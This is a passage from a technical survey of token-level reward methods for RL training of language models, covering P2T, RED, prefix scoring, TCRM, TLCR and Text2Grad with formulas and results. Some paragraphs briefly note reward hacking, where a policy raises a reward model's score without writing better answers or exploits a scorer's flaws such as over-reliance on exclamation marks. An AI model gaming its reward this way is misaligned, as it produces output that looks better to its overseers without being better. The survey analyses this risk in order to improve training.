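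$$I_i \approx \nabla_{\mathbf e_i} R \cdot (\mathbf e_i - \mathbf e_\varnothing).$$

A single forward and backward pass through the scorer gives the gradient for every token. But swapping one word for another is not a small change, and the experiments don't compare these estimates with the effects of actual replacements.

Wu, Tan and colleagues call the method P2T, for process-to-token. They applied it to process reward models, so their scorers had learned from judgements more detailed than whole-text labels. "Training-free" means only that they didn't train another model to assign the token rewards. If a step has reward $R_s$, each of its tokens receives

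$$r_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|},$$

where $\eta = 0.5$ by default. They add this to the advantage that GRPO computes from the final answer. Every token gets the full step reward plus a bonus for influence, so the total grows with the length of the step.

The formula uses the size of each token's influence on the score but ignores its sign, so in a step that the scorer rates highly, a token that lowered the score gets a larger reward than one that made no difference. A version that kept the signs did worse, averaging 52.6% accuracy on seven maths benchmarks instead of 53.8%. Wu, Tan and colleagues suggest this was because the positive and negative terms were out of balance.

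The table shows how the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed as they added each part of the reward.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.3% |
| Final answer only | 48.0% |
| Final answer and step reward | 50.6% |
| Final answer and P2T rewards | 53.8% |

Wu, Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the gain over rewarding only the final answer comes from dividing credit within steps. It's hard to see how the formula could have such a large effect. In a step of 100 tokens, the average weight is 0.01, so the bonus raises the average token's reward by only 0.5%. Even a token with a fifth of the step's influence gets 10% more. Yet adding the bonus raised accuracy by 3.2 points, while halving or doubling $\eta$ changed it by at most 0.6 points. They report one accuracy figure per setting, so differences between training runs may account for some of the gain.

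The choice of neutral token also had a large effect. Accuracy was 53.8% with the padding token, 52.5% with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary and 51.4% with an embedding of zeros. It fell to 50.3% with the token that marks the end of a reply, slightly below the result with no division of credit. A word's measured influence therefore depends on what replaces it, and no replacement is obviously correct.

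The method improved every model tested. Its average maths gains over GRPO ranged from 2.5 points for Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode to 9.4 points for a small Llama model. On a mixture of maths and coding tasks, P2T averaged 40.7%, against 36.0% for PRIME and 33.5% for GRPO. But P2T used a reward model trained to judge individual steps, while PRIME learned only from right-or-wrong labels. P2T's results also depended on the choice of reward model. With the weakest of three, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.0% on maths.

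### Dividing by sentence before dividing by token

Assigning credit more finely may not always be better. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *S2T-RLHF* that people judge whole claims and instructions, so a reward model trained on their preferences contains little reliable information about single tokens. Dividing its score too finely can turn small errors in the model into large, misleading differences between tokens.

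The method first replaces each sentence with several variants and measures how the score changes. It uses these changes to estimate which shifts in the sentence's meaning affect the score. A rule from bargaining theory then gives each sentence a share of the total, and a small network divides that share among the sentence's tokens. All the shares are positive, so a bad sentence in a good answer still earns a positive reward, as it does with attention weights.

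The small network trains on the same loss as the policy, which is risky. In the form that Chen, Zhu and colleagues give, the network can lower the loss for a well-scored sentence by moving credit to tokens to which the policy already gives high probability, where it has the least left to learn. The method limits the size of the adjustments, which may reduce this problem.

They trained Gemma-2-9B on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the results. Their method won 53.0% of comparisons with ordinary training and lost 36.5%. Against SCAR, it won 48.1% and lost 43.1%. With a reward model as a second judge, there was almost no difference from SCAR, with 45.8% wins and 44.1% losses.

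Tests of the method's parts give mixed support to the argument against fine division. Versions that adjusted only the token rewards were more likely to become unstable early in training at high learning rates. But GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method to the sentence-only version by 19 points and to the token-only version by 7, which suggests that the token-only version gave better answers. The second judge's margins suggest the opposite. Both judges preferred the full method to the sentence-only version, so some division within sentences seems to help. Phrases may be fine enough, since SCAR got about the same reward with them as with single tokens.

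### Explaining a score and choosing the next word

Even a perfect account of why a text received its score may be the wrong reward for training. Attribution measures what each word in a finished text contributed to the score, but the policy has only a prefix when it picks the next word, so its reward should indicate which choice would lead to the best result.

The difference can change which word a learner prefers. Suppose "The food was great" scores 0.95 and "The food was not great" scores 0.2. In "not great", the Shapley value of "great" is the average of $0.95 - 0.5 = 0.45$ and $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, which is 0.175. In "not bad", the value of "bad" is −0.025. So after "not", a learner that uses the reward from that step onwards will prefer "great", even though the finished text scores 0.2 with "great" and 0.7 with "bad".

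The Shapley value of "great" includes its effect in a sentence without "not". That effect is part of a fair explanation, but it is irrelevant to a policy that has already written "not". The method penalizes "not" instead, with a value of −0.475, and the policy learns to avoid the word.

SCAR can reduce this error by mixing in the ordinary final reward. In the example, this corrects the order only if Shapley values make up less than about 71% of the mixture. Cao, Zhang and colleagues used 80% Shapley values for reviews and helpful answers and 100% for summaries, and still got good results. This suggests that such conflicts are uncommon in these tasks or that other texts outweigh them. Most pairs of words interact less strongly than "not" and "great".

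Attribution also compares a word with a blank or a neutral token, while training the policy needs the advantage, which compares the word with others the policy might have written. For example, removing a closing bracket from a computer program breaks it, so leave-one-out gives the bracket a lot of credit. But a competent policy almost always writes the bracket, so its advantage is close to zero. Rewarding a token that is already nearly certain does little harm by itself, but in a return-preserving split it leaves less credit for more difficult choices.

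Accurate attribution can make a scorer's mistakes easier to exploit. If a sentiment classifier relies too heavily on exclamation marks, attribution gives them a large share of the credit, and the policy can learn to add them sooner than it would from a single final score. Chan and colleagues recognise this risk in their own method. They saw no more exploitation than with ordinary training, but did not study the question fully.

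## Scoring unfinished texts and taking differences

Attribution needs a finished text, but a scorer that can read unfinished texts allows a more direct method. It scores the prefix before and after each token and rewards the token with the change. With $\Phi(s)$ for the scorer's output on a text $s$, finished or not, the reward is

$$\tilde r_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) .$$

The invented classifier gives "The food was" 0.5, "The food was not" 0.3 and "The food was not bad" 0.7. So "not" gets −0.2 and "bad" gets +0.4. The Shapley calculation included the same two changes, from adding "not" first, but averaged them with the changes from the opposite order. Prefix differences use only the order in which the policy wrote the words.

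When we add up the rewards, the scores in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1) .$$

The total is the final score minus the prompt's score, here $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$, so the best policy stays the same.

Each reward depends only on the prefix and the next token, so this is true potential-based shaping, unlike attention weights or Shapley values. Taking differences also resolves the conflict over "not great". After "not", the word "bad" gets $+0.4$ and "great" gets $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, so even a learner that uses only immediate rewards makes the better choice. The same learner can still go wrong one word earlier, because "not" gets $-0.2$ and the learner will avoid it. A score of 0.3 may be fair for "The food was not" as it stands, but it poorly predicts the final score of a sentence that ends at 0.7.

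### RED

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses prefix differences to train language models with an ordinary reward model. Such a model is a transformer with a small output layer, called a head, that turns the representation of the last token into a score. In the usual design, a token's representation depends only on that token and earlier ones. One pass through a text therefore gives a representation of every prefix, and RED applies the existing head to each of them and subtracts neighbouring scores. This takes very little extra computation and requires no new training of the reward model. The equations and pseudocode in the RED paper use only the original head, although Zhang describes RED as fitting a separate linear probe to the reward model's internal representations.

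Li and colleagues prove that shaping leaves every token's exact advantage unchanged. They offer this as reassurance that RED keeps the right optimum, but it also means that RED can't help a learner that already knows the exact advantages. Any benefit must come from errors in estimating them. PPO builds its estimates from one-step errors, $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is its value network. Before the last token the ordinary reward is zero, so with RED's rewards the error becomes

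$$\delta_t = \bigl[V(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\bigr] - \bigl[V(s_t) + \Phi(s_t)\bigr] .$$

The same holds for the last token. RED is therefore equivalent to adding the prefix scores to the value network's estimates. The network has less to learn if the prefix scores predict the final score well, but otherwise it has to learn to cancel them.

The main experiments used three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on question answering and on summarizing Reddit posts. The table gives the average reward after training, then the win rate against the starting model minus the loss rate, as judged by GPT-4.

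| Task and base model | Reward, PPO | Reward, PPO with RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, Llama 3 | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, Llama 3 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.62 | 1.67 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

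RED raised the reward in all six cases, but GPT-4's evaluations showed a clear improvement in only three. For Llama 3 on questions, the reward rose a lot while GPT-4's margin barely changed, so the policy may have learned to score higher on the reward model without writing better answers.

The paper's scores for ordinary PPO and for the attention split on question answering match those in the anonymous submission cited in the last section. The two documents almost certainly describe the same experiments, so they count as one failed replication of the attention split.

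RED did worse in some runs with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. With Llama 3 and a simple average of the two, RED lowered the helpfulness score from 14.87 to 14.24, below the starting model's 14.42, although it improved the harm score. With LLaMA and RLOO, it raised helpfulness but reduced the share of safe answers from 44.2% to 37.0%. Li and colleagues say RLOO failed to separate the two goals.

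They also tested whether credit has to be divided accurately. They added random noise to each token's reward and subtracted the total noise from the last token's reward, so that the return stayed the same. RED beat the single final reward even when the noise was as large as the natural spread of the rewards. They interpret this as robustness, but the noisy rewards would still have had a correlation of about 0.7 with the originals, so the test doesn't show that it is irrelevant which tokens get the credit.

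### Why the scores of prefixes may be arbitrary

RED depends on a reward model's scores for unfinished texts, but reward models are ordinarily trained only on comparisons of full texts. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a model trained this way may give any unfinished text any score.

The proof applies the first section's counting of equations to prefixes. The score of a prefix is the sum of the token rewards so far:

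$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) = \sum_{i \le t} r(s_i, a_i) .$$

Comparisons of full texts constrain this sum only at the end of a text, so the earlier scores can take any value. The invented classifier could score "The food was not" at 0.3, 5 or −40 without changing its output for any finished sentence.

Rashid and colleagues give the example of a reward model that scores every unfinished prefix at zero and the complete text at $c$. This model fits the preference data perfectly, but the differences between its successive scores reproduce the sparse reward, with zero for every token except the last, which gets $c$.

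Their main concern is guided decoding, which steers a frozen language model as it writes. At each step, the program takes the $k$ most likely next tokens and ranks them by

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + \beta\, \Phi(s + a) .$$

All the candidates follow the same prefix, so subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from each score would not change the ranking. Guided decoding therefore in effect uses prefix differences too, but without the shaping theorem's guarantee. PPO eventually receives the real final score, which corrects bad prefix scores on average. In guided decoding, a bad prefix score leads directly to a bad token, so bad prefix scores are a much more serious problem for decoding than for RED.

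Even if the training loss permits senseless scores for prefixes, a real network uses the same parameters for prefixes and full texts, so its prefix scores could still be sensible. Rashid and colleagues checked this with 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, some cut short. They compared an ordinary reward model's choices with those of two people who picked the more promising summary in each pair. Excluding ties, the model agreed with people on 80% of pairs of full summaries, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of pairs cut to a quarter, half and three quarters of their length. There were only about ten pairs at each length, so the individual percentages are unreliable.

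Nikulkov's test on half-finished responses, described in the section on probability ratios, provides much stronger evidence. The seven ordinary reward models were 48.0% to 60.1% accurate on first halves, compared with 83.9% to 93.5% on whole texts. The two largest models had the best half-text accuracy, so size may help, but even they were wrong about 40% of the time.

RED works even with such scores. Comparing the first halves of two different responses is hard, and a reward model that fails at it could still detect when one token spoils a sentence. PPO's value network can also learn to cancel scores that don't help.

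### What a prefix's score can mean

To make prefix scores reliable, we first have to decide what they should measure. The main proposals answer this differently.

| Method | Meaning of a prefix's score |
|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | The average final score when the current policy finishes the text |
| Training every prefix on the final label | The typical outcome of training texts that begin this way |
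| Controlled Decoding | The average final score when the base model finishes the text |
| Best-completion scoring | The score of the best text that begins this way |
| Temporally coherent reward modelling | The average final score of training texts that begin this way |

### Finishing the text many times

With sampled continuations, the policy completes a prefix several times, and the prefix's score is the average score of the completed texts. SeqGAN and the slower baseline in Upadhyay et al.'s experiments both work this way. The scorer is applied only to finished texts, so the theorem doesn't apply, and scoring prefixes requires no training loss. VinePPO (Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a recent version for reasoning models, uses these averages in place of PPO's value network. According to Zhang, it improved on PPO on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH.

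The number of extra tokens the policy must generate grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more prefixes and each one takes longer to finish. With eight continuations per prefix, a text of 1,000 tokens requires about 4 million extra tokens. An answer of 23,000 tokens, the average for DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems, requires about 2 billion. Scoring only the prefixes that end at a step or segment boundary makes the method practical.

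Averages of a few samples are also noisy. If the policy solves a problem half the time, the average of eight attempts has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.25. Detecting a token that raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points would take more than 1,000 continuations per prefix. Zhang adds that feeding a text back into a model may not recreate the exact internal state in which the model first wrote it, which adds more noise.

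### Training every prefix on the final label

A cheaper solution is to train the scorer on prefixes as well as full texts. People rarely label unfinished texts, so each prefix inherits the label of the text it came from. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), Deng and Raffel trained a scorer for guided decoding with a squared error at every prefix. Leaving aside any weights on the terms, the loss for a text with score $R$ is

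$$\sum_t \bigl(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - R\bigr)^2 .$$

If many training texts share a prefix, the score that minimises this loss is the average of their final scores. For example, if half the reviews that begin "The food was not" are positive (1) and half are negative (0), the scorer learns 0.5 for that prefix.

Rashid and colleagues use preferences instead. For each length $i$, they cut both texts in a comparison to their first $i$ tokens and train the scorer to prefer the beginning of the winner:

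$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\Phi(y^W_{1:i}) - \Phi(y^L_{1:i})\bigr) .$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that a text starting with one prefix is preferred to a text starting with the other. This probability is based on the comparisons in the dataset, not on what the policy would write.

They tested the scorer in guided decoding on summaries, dialogue and UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. The table gives average scores from a separate full-text reward model over 100 prompts, with standard errors of 0.08 to 0.28. Greedy decoding always picks the highest-ranked token.

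| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Full-text scorer, greedy | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Prefix-trained scorer, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| Prefix-trained scorer, sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of ten complete answers | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

The greedy rows are the fairest comparison. Prefix training helped clearly on summaries, somewhat on instructions and not at all on dialogue. In a translation test, the full-text scorer lowered the BLEU score of greedy decoding from 31.7 to 29.4, while the prefix-trained scorer raised it to 33.2. The margins of error were about 3.5 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

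Choosing the best of ten complete answers did far better than guided decoding on dialogue and instructions. Evidently, one judgement of a finished answer is more reliable than many judgements of unfinished ones. Guided decoding can take less computation, depending on the size of the scorer. With ten candidates per token, it added about half the base model's computation when the scorer was one-twentieth the size of the language model, but 4.3 times the base model's computation in the summary experiments, where the two were closer in size.

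### The average outcome or the best one

*Controlled Decoding* (Mudgal and colleagues, 2024) trains a value function, a network that predicts the average score an unfinished text will get once the base model completes it. The base model completes each prefix, a full-text reward model scores the result, and training minimises the squared difference between the network's prediction and that score. Unlike prefix training on a fixed dataset, this method scores what the base model itself would write, so the network must be retrained for every new base model.

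In Rashid and colleagues' tests, Controlled Decoding did only slightly better than unguided sampling, scoring 0.32 on summaries, −1.08 on dialogue and −0.04 on instructions. A competitor ran these tests, so the method's designers might have obtained better results.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticised both approaches, including their own, in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. Suppose that "very good" beats "not bad", while "not bad" beats "very bad" and "very dull". The best answer begins with "very", but "not bad" wins two of the three comparisons, so prefix training gives "not" a higher score than "very". The result depends on which texts are in the dataset.

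Rashid and colleagues argue that a value meant to improve the base model shouldn't depend on that model's mistakes, as it does in Controlled Decoding. In their example, after one prefix the base model writes a text worth 6 half the time and a text worth −6 otherwise. After another, it always writes a text worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding scores the second prefix higher, even though only the first can lead to the best text.

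They propose scoring a prefix by its best possible completion. Searching every completion is impossible, so they train the scorer to satisfy a condition between neighbouring prefixes:

$$\Phi(s) = \max_a \Phi(s + a) .$$

If this holds at every step, the prompt's score equals the score of the best finished text. Training combines a Bradley-Terry loss with temporal-difference learning, which moves each prefix's score towards the scores one step later. The network also scores every possible next token at once, so guided decoding needs one call per step instead of one per candidate. This cut the average generation time for summaries from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. Rashid and colleagues describe the quality as competitive with earlier methods.

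Whether the average or the maximum is right depends on what happens after the next token. If the base model finishes the text unaided, a certain 4 is better than a coin toss between 6 and −6. If the scorer guides every later token as well, and can tell the good continuation from the bad one, the first prefix is better. A policy trained with a penalty for drifting from the reference model falls between these cases. Its correct value is the soft value from the section on probability ratios, which for the first prefix is

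$$\beta \log\bigl(0.5\, e^{6/\beta} + 0.5\, e^{-6/\beta}\bigr) .$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is 5.3, so the first prefix is better. With $\beta$ above about 3, the penalty keeps the policy so close to the base model's 50/50 choice that the second prefix is better.

With best-completion scores, the differences are never positive, because the best completion of a longer prefix can't beat the best completion of the shorter prefix it extends. A token gets zero if the best text is still possible after it, and a penalty otherwise. But most mistakes in a long text can be corrected later. After a wrong step in a maths solution, the model can still write that the step was wrong and start again, so the best completion is still a correct answer. A perfect best-completion score would therefore barely penalise the error, whereas the average outcome would fall if the policy rarely notices its mistakes.

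### Temporally coherent reward modelling

To make a reward model forecast its own final score, Nikulkov's TCRM adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + a_1 \sum_t \bigl(\Phi(s_t) - \overline{R}\bigr)^2 + a_2 \sum_t \bigl(\Phi(s_t) - \overline{\Phi(s_{t+1})}\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $R$ is the model's score for the full text, and the sums cover both texts in a comparison. The first penalty pulls every prefix's score towards the final score, and the second pulls it towards the score one token later. The bars mark targets that training holds fixed, so that the prefix scores move towards the final score and not the reverse. Nikulkov proves that, under suitable conditions, each penalty is minimized when a prefix's score equals the expected final score given the text so far. The main experiments used weights of $a_1 = 0.01$ and $a_2 = 0.1$.

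The two penalties work better together. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on first halves was 53.4% with neither penalty, 61.1% with the second alone, 77.9% with the first alone and 84.7% with both. Penalties that are too strong make the scores of whole texts less accurate. For example, raising $a_1$ to 1, with no second penalty, cut accuracy on whole texts from 92.6% to 72.8%.

Small models gained much less. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, TCRM reached 63.5% and 57.6% on first halves, while a DPO ratio reached 73.6% and 75.3%. The scores aren't exact expectations even in larger models, and Nikulkov found larger errors for short prefixes. TCRM averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench and the attention split only 24.7, which suggests that the attention split seldom identifies the first wrong step.

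In one example, a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The TCRM score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. An ordinary reward model's score fluctuated throughout the response.

Nikulkov's PPO experiments gave the reward at the last token and used TCRM as the value network, instead of using these differences as rewards. But by the identity given for RED, PPO with frozen prefix scores as its value network is the same as PPO with prefix differences as rewards and no value network. The frozen version reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar reward scores on test prompts. A version that trained a small add-on to the value network produced answers that a language-model judge preferred 33.7% of the time, against 34.3% for ordinary PPO.

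### Differences between sentences

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, take differences only at the ends of sentences, on the grounds that a single token often has no clear meaning. The reward for a sentence is the score at its end minus the score at the end of the sentence before. To train on preferences between whole responses, they combine the sentence rewards with weights $w_i$, so that a response with $n$ sentences scores

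$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(\Phi_i - \Phi_{i-1}),$$

where $\Phi_i$ is the score after sentence $i$.

With equal weights, the sum telescopes and leaves only the score of the full text minus the score of the prompt. Training would then be the same as for an ordinary reward model, and the theorem of Rashid et al. would apply again. Qiu and colleagues therefore let the network learn the weights with an attention mechanism. Rearranging the sum shows what this changes:

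$$w_n \Phi_n - w_1 \Phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (w_i - w_{i+1})\,\Phi_i .$$

The intermediate scores now affect the loss wherever neighbouring weights differ. Training can therefore adjust these scores, but the loss doesn't require them to be forecasts. The method also multiplies the rewards by the weights when it trains the policy. Because the weights depend on the finished response, an early sentence's reward can change with what comes later, as with the attention split, so the shaping theorem doesn't apply.

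RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The sentence model averaged 80.7% on it, a whole-text model 78.0%, and a token-level model 76.4%. Qiu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each kind of reward and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the resulting models on AlpacaEval. The table shows the sentence method's win rate, with and without a correction for length.

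| Opponent | Win rate (%) | Length-corrected win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.1 | 62.0 |
| Whole-text reward | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Token rewards | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Sentence differences from a whole-text reward model | 76.5 | 59.5 |
| Sentence model, single final reward | 55.8 | 53.4 |

After the correction, the method did only slightly better than an ordinary final reward. The fourth baseline is the most relevant to RED because it takes differences between the scores of a reward model trained only on full texts. The sentence method beat this baseline by almost as much as it beat the untrained starting model. Qiu and colleagues conclude that such reward models make errors on incomplete responses.

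That result seems to contradict RED's. One likely reason is that Qiu and colleagues' version of Reinforce++ has no value network. Apart from the drift penalty, each token's multiplier is then the final score minus the score of the text up to the last completed sentence. If the score of that unfinished text is arbitrary, it adds noise that nothing removes, whereas PPO's value network can learn to cancel it.

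The learned weights mattered more than the differences. When Qiu and colleagues kept the differences but replaced the weights with a plain average, the policy won 24.8% of comparisons with the full method. When they kept the weights but used each sentence's raw score instead of the difference, the policy won 47.1%.

### Forecasts that go out of date

All these measures except the best completion depend on which policy finishes the text. Suppose that early in training the policy follows "The food was not" equally often with "bad", which scores 0.7, and "great", which scores 0.2. The value of the prefix is then 0.45. If "The food was very" has a value of 0.55, "very" is the better choice. Later the policy learns to write "bad" nine times in ten, which raises the value of "The food was not" to 0.65 and makes "not" the better choice. A scorer frozen at the start of training would still rate "very"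 higher.

For a learner that uses full returns, the outdated score is only a poor baseline, and the final rewards will eventually favour "not". Guided decoding, or a learner that uses only the immediate reward, never corrects the mistake.

Sampled continuations stay up to date because the current policy writes them. A scorer trained on prefixes starts out slightly wrong, since its training texts usually come from other writers, and its error grows as the policy changes. Controlled Decoding fits its scorer to the base model, which matches the policy at the start of training but not at the end. In theory, the best completion stays the same as the policy changes, but the scorer's estimate of it can still be wrong on texts unlike its training data.

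Nikulkov acknowledges that TCRM's forecasts assume continuations like those in the training data. On other datasets, accuracy fell no more for half-texts than for full texts, and the frozen scorer worked throughout the PPO run. But the policy in that run drifted 26% less from its starting point than with ordinary PPO, which would have kept the forecasts accurate for longer. A longer run with a weaker penalty on drift would be a harder test.

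Updating the prefix scorer during training doesn't distort the return as long as the same version scores every prefix of a given text, because the differences still telescope. The updates need no new human labels, since a frozen full-text reward model can score the policy's latest answers to supply the targets. PPO's value network already learns in much this way, but Nikulkov found that its forecasts took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, while TCRM's were good from the first step.

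## Training a token classifier on edited or marked texts

Feedback on whole texts provides no direct evidence about which words were good. To provide that evidence, someone can mark or correct the words in a text, and a classifier can be trained to predict the marks for new texts. Much recent work gets the marks from a stronger language model, which is far cheaper than paying people.

### Labels from one revision

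Suppose a rater compares two answers to "Who wrote Emma?" and rejects "Jane Eyre wrote Emma in about 1815." A stronger model revises this to "Jane Austen wrote the novel Emma in 1815." A program then finds the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the rejected answer into the revision. The number of these edits is the Levenshtein distance, which is 4 here if each word is a token.

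| Edit | Tokens in the rejected answer | Tokens in the revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Jane, wrote, Emma, in, 1815, full stop: neutral | The same tokens: neutral |
| Substituted | Eyre: negative | Austen: positive |
| Deleted | about: negative | – |
| Inserted | – | the, novel: positive |

The smallest set of edits isn't always the most sensible one. Suppose the model changes "The capital is Sydney, obviously." to "The capital of Australia is Canberra." A person would say it added "of Australia", replaced "Sydney", and cut the comma and "obviously", for a total of five token edits. Substituting four tokens gives the same result with one fewer edit, so the program matches "is" with "of" and labels "is" negative in the first answer and positive in the second.

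Omissions cause a different problem. If an answer leaves out a safety warning, the revision adds one, but no token in the original answer gets a negative label for the omission.

### Confidence as a reward

*TLCR* (Yoon and colleagues, 2024) turns labels like these into a reward. GPT-4 reads both answers, works out why the rater preferred one, and revises the other with as few changes as possible. A classifier based on Llama-2-7B then learns to predict each token's label from the prompt and the tokens so far. Its target is 1 for a positive token, 0 for a negative one and 0.5 for a neutral one. With $D(s_t,a_t)$ for the classifier's output, the reward is

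$$r_t = 2D(s_t,a_t) - 1,$$

which lies between −1 and 1.

Yoon and colleagues describe this reward as reflecting how good or bad a token is. But the classifier's loss is lowest when its output equals the average target. With enough data, $D$ therefore approaches $P(\text{positive}) + \tfrac12 P(\text{neutral})$, and the reward approaches

$$r_t = P(\text{positive}) - P(\text{negative}).$$

This measures how consistently GPT-4 changes a token, which may differ from how much the token matters. A spelling mistake that GPT-4 always corrects gets −1, while a dangerous claim that it corrects half the time gets −0.5.

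The experiments used a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, with Llama-2-7B as the policy. GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Method | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.90 |
| PPO, whole-text reward trained on GPT-4's revisions | 4.21 |
| DPO | 4.33 |
| FIGA, an earlier method with fixed token rewards | 4.35 |
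| PPO, whole-text reward trained on human preferences | 4.68 |
| ReMax, another method with a whole-text reward | 4.76 |
| TLCR with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 4.89 |
| TLCR | 5.04 |

The second row shows that GPT-4's revisions alone don't explain the improvement, since with a whole-text reward they did worse than the original human preferences. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred TLCR's answers to ordinary PPO's 77.2% of the time and to the fixed-reward version's 60.8% of the time.

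GPT-4 wrote the positive tokens and also judged both benchmarks, so the classifier may partly reward wording that GPT-4 likes. Human judgements suggest that this doesn't fully explain TLCR's results. For each of 100 prompts, five people chose the best of four answers, which came from TLCR, fine-tuning, ordinary PPO and the fixed-reward version. They picked TLCR's answer 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

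Rewards of only one sign distort length, as Wulfmeier and colleagues found with adversarial imitation. Yoon and colleagues' policy wrote longer answers when they removed the negative rewards and shorter answers when they removed the positive ones. Using both signs prevented these problems in their runs, but a classifier slightly biased in either direction could bring them back.

### Using the revision as the better text

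*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also used revisions but did not label tokens. Claude 2 edited the less preferred answer without seeing the preferred one. A reward network then learned to give the edited version a higher average token reward than the original, using the usual Bradley-Terry preference loss.

Such a pair is useful because most of its tokens are the same in both versions. If the versions are equally long, the rewards before the first edit cancel, as they do for any two answers that begin alike, so fewer tokens can receive credit. However, tokens after the first edit have different prefixes, so their rewards can differ. In the example about *Emma*, the network could lower its loss by giving "wrote" a higher reward after "Jane Austen" than after "Jane Eyre". Xu and colleagues assume that kept tokens have the same reward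 in both versions, but the loss doesn't enforce this.

They trained LLaMA-7B and asked Claude to compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO with ordinary preferences | 46.5 ± 1.8 |
| PPO with edited pairs and a whole-text reward | 51.2 ± 1.8 |
| PPO with edited pairs and token rewards | 51.6 ± 1.8 |

Almost all the gain came from the edited pairs, and the token rewards added only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. In TLCR, by contrast, revisions helped only when they provided token labels. The two experiments used different datasets, editors and judges, and the ordinary PPO score here comes from an earlier paper, so the gain from editing is uncertain too.

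Token rewards cut the time PPO needed to reach its best performance from four hours to two. Xu and colleagues also report that training on edited pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 58.2% to 85.2%. They don't specify whether they tested both models on the same pairs. The test for the model trained on edited pairs may have been easier if it included Claude's edits, because a model can learn to recognise Claude's style.

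### Critiques tied to phrases

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to criticise an answer without rewriting it. GPT-4o reasons about the answer, writes a short critique, and then quotes good and poor phrases based on that critique, with at most two of each for summaries. Tokens in good phrases get a reward of +1, tokens in poor phrases get −1, and the rest get 0. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to write these critiques and select the phrases, and its selections provide the rewards for PPO.

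| Task and measure | Before reinforcement learning | PPO with a whole-text reward | Text2Grad without the reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Python problems solved (%) | 61.1 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 22.6 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

The quality of the marks matters. When GPT-4o marked phrases without reasoning first (third column), the policy did worse than ordinary PPO on two of the three tasks, and it scored below the starting model on Python.

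Marking more tokens didn't help either. On summaries, the standard version marked about 30% of tokens. A version that labelled individual tokens marked about 70%, including many function words, and scored only 0.196.

Wang and colleagues also argue from theory that token rewards make early credit assignment nearly three times as effective. They assume that PPO discounts rewards by 5% for each token of delay, so a reward given 20 tokens before the end counts 2.8 times as much as one given at the end. This is true, but the gain comes from the reward's timing, so a reward for the wrong phrase would get the same boost.

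Giving every token in a phrase the same reward may also be too crude, but two alternatives that Wang and colleagues tried scored worse. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that models tend to give the first token of a wrong phrase a low probability and the following tokens much higher ones. Once a model has wrongly written "Elon", for example, "Musk" is a natural continuation. This suggests penalising the first token most. However, when Wang and colleagues made the rewards shrink over the course of each phrase, the summary score fell from 0.291 to 0.253. Giving full rewards only to nouns and verbs lowered it to 0.237.

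### Paying people to mark errors

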